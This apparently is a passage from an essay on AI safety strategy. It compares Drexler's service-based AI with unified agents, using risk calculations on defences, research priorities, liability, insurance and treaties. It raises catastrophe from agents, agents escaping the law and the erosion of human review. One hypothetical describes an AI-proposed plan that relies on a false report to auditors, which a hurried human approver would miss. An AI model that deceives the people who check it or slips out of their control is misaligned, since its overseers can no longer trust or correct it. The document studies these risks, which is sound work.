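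Dai's objection can make the choice look starker than it is, because even a short head start has some value. Suppose the defences take 24 months to build, and each month in which agents exist without them carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. With no head start, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%. If agents arrive six months after work on the defences begins, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 17%. Drexler also expects the world's AI capacity as a whole to exceed that of any single system, so early agents would face opponents with far more computing power. But he admits elsewhere in the report that rapid automated research could open a wide gap between the leading group and the rest. If the leading group builds the agent, the agent may have more computing power than its opponents.

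### Who makes the strategic decisions

Drexler argues in chapter 27 that people will hand over tactics but keep control of strategy, which is a reason to expect *a* to stay low where the stakes are highest. He adds that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a list of excellent options. A leader in a hurry could skim the list and choose by gut feeling. People can also approve a fast response in advance, as American planners did with a nuclear strategy that they revised over decades but that provided for immediate retaliation. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

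Such a list weakens Ngo's argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that competition will remove chief executives who cannot improve on an AI's advice. If the ten best strategies are within 1% of one another in value, a chief executive who picks among them on instinct costs the company at most 1%, and few boards would fire someone they trust to save that much.

However, the human choice adds little delay because it decides so little. Someone who picks from a list in one minute cannot know which options are missing, or that one on the list relies on a false report to the auditors in its third year. Real control would require someone to question the plan, ask for alternatives and check its premises, which takes weeks and does slow a company down. This pressure reduced human review within about two years at the software company that He and colleagues studied, though nobody had to dismiss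 the reviewers. Leaders may likewise keep their authority, in Drexler's sense, long after they stop using much of it.

### Where safety research would save most

Ngo concluded that researchers should concentrate on unified agents. He expected agents to overtake services eventually, and he thought that if both kinds of superintelligence existed, agents would be much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. He held this conclusion less confidently than his other views, and he allowed an exception if research on services proved much easier.

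The sums are right, but they omit how much of the work each kind of system does. In the earlier illustration, agents do 80% of the work and contribute 16 points of risk, while services contribute 0.4. Making agents 10% safer cuts risk by 1.6 points and making services 90% safer cuts it by 0.36, so Ngo's advice holds. If agents do only 10% of the work, they contribute 2 points and services 1.8. Improving agents then cuts risk by 0.2 points and improving services cuts it by 1.62, which reverses the advice. The two improvements cut risk equally when agents do about 47% of the work.

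Research can also change how much of the work agents do. Moving ten percentage points of the work from agents to services cuts risk by 1.8 points, slightly more than making agents a tenth safer would if they did 80% of the work. Engineers who make a safe system faster or cheaper may therefore reduce risk as much as those who study dangerous systems, even if their work isn't called safety research.

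### What would preserve the advantage

A small capability gap would help the most, because it works without enforcement. If a service is nearly as good as an agent, most customers have little reason to risk using the agent. But a small average gap is not enough, because agents would still take over the jobs where the gap was widest. Those may include cyberattacks and warfare, where speed matters and caution is rare.

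Liability can make up for a moderate gap in capability by charging developers for the danger. Aguirre wanted strict liability for systems that combine his three properties, so that developers would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. But companies can go bankrupt. Suppose a project run by an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A company with assets of $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It will prefer the agent to a harmless service if the agent earns it an extra $6 million. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would correct this, since an insurer would charge at least $100 million. No insurer could cover the end of civilisation, so the law must also limit the worst risks directly.

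Such limits would have to apply in many countries. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of a race in which each competitor gains by taking more risk, and they ask for legislation and treaties as well as guardrails. Ngo thought that people should not rely on global coordination, because it is hard and humans are generally bad at it. A government that can get most of the benefits of advanced AI from non-agents gives up less by signing a treaty and has less to gain by cheating on it. If agents are far more capable, governments have much more reason to cheat, and the calculation with 100 projects suggests that even a few dozen violations could be too many.

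Defences would protect people from any agents that escape the law, if they were ready in time. Drexler's defences include wide surveillance of physical capabilities, which many people would resist while the threat was still hypothetical. If Dai is right about the timing, governments cannot wait for superhuman services to prepare the defences and would have to start with the services already on sale.
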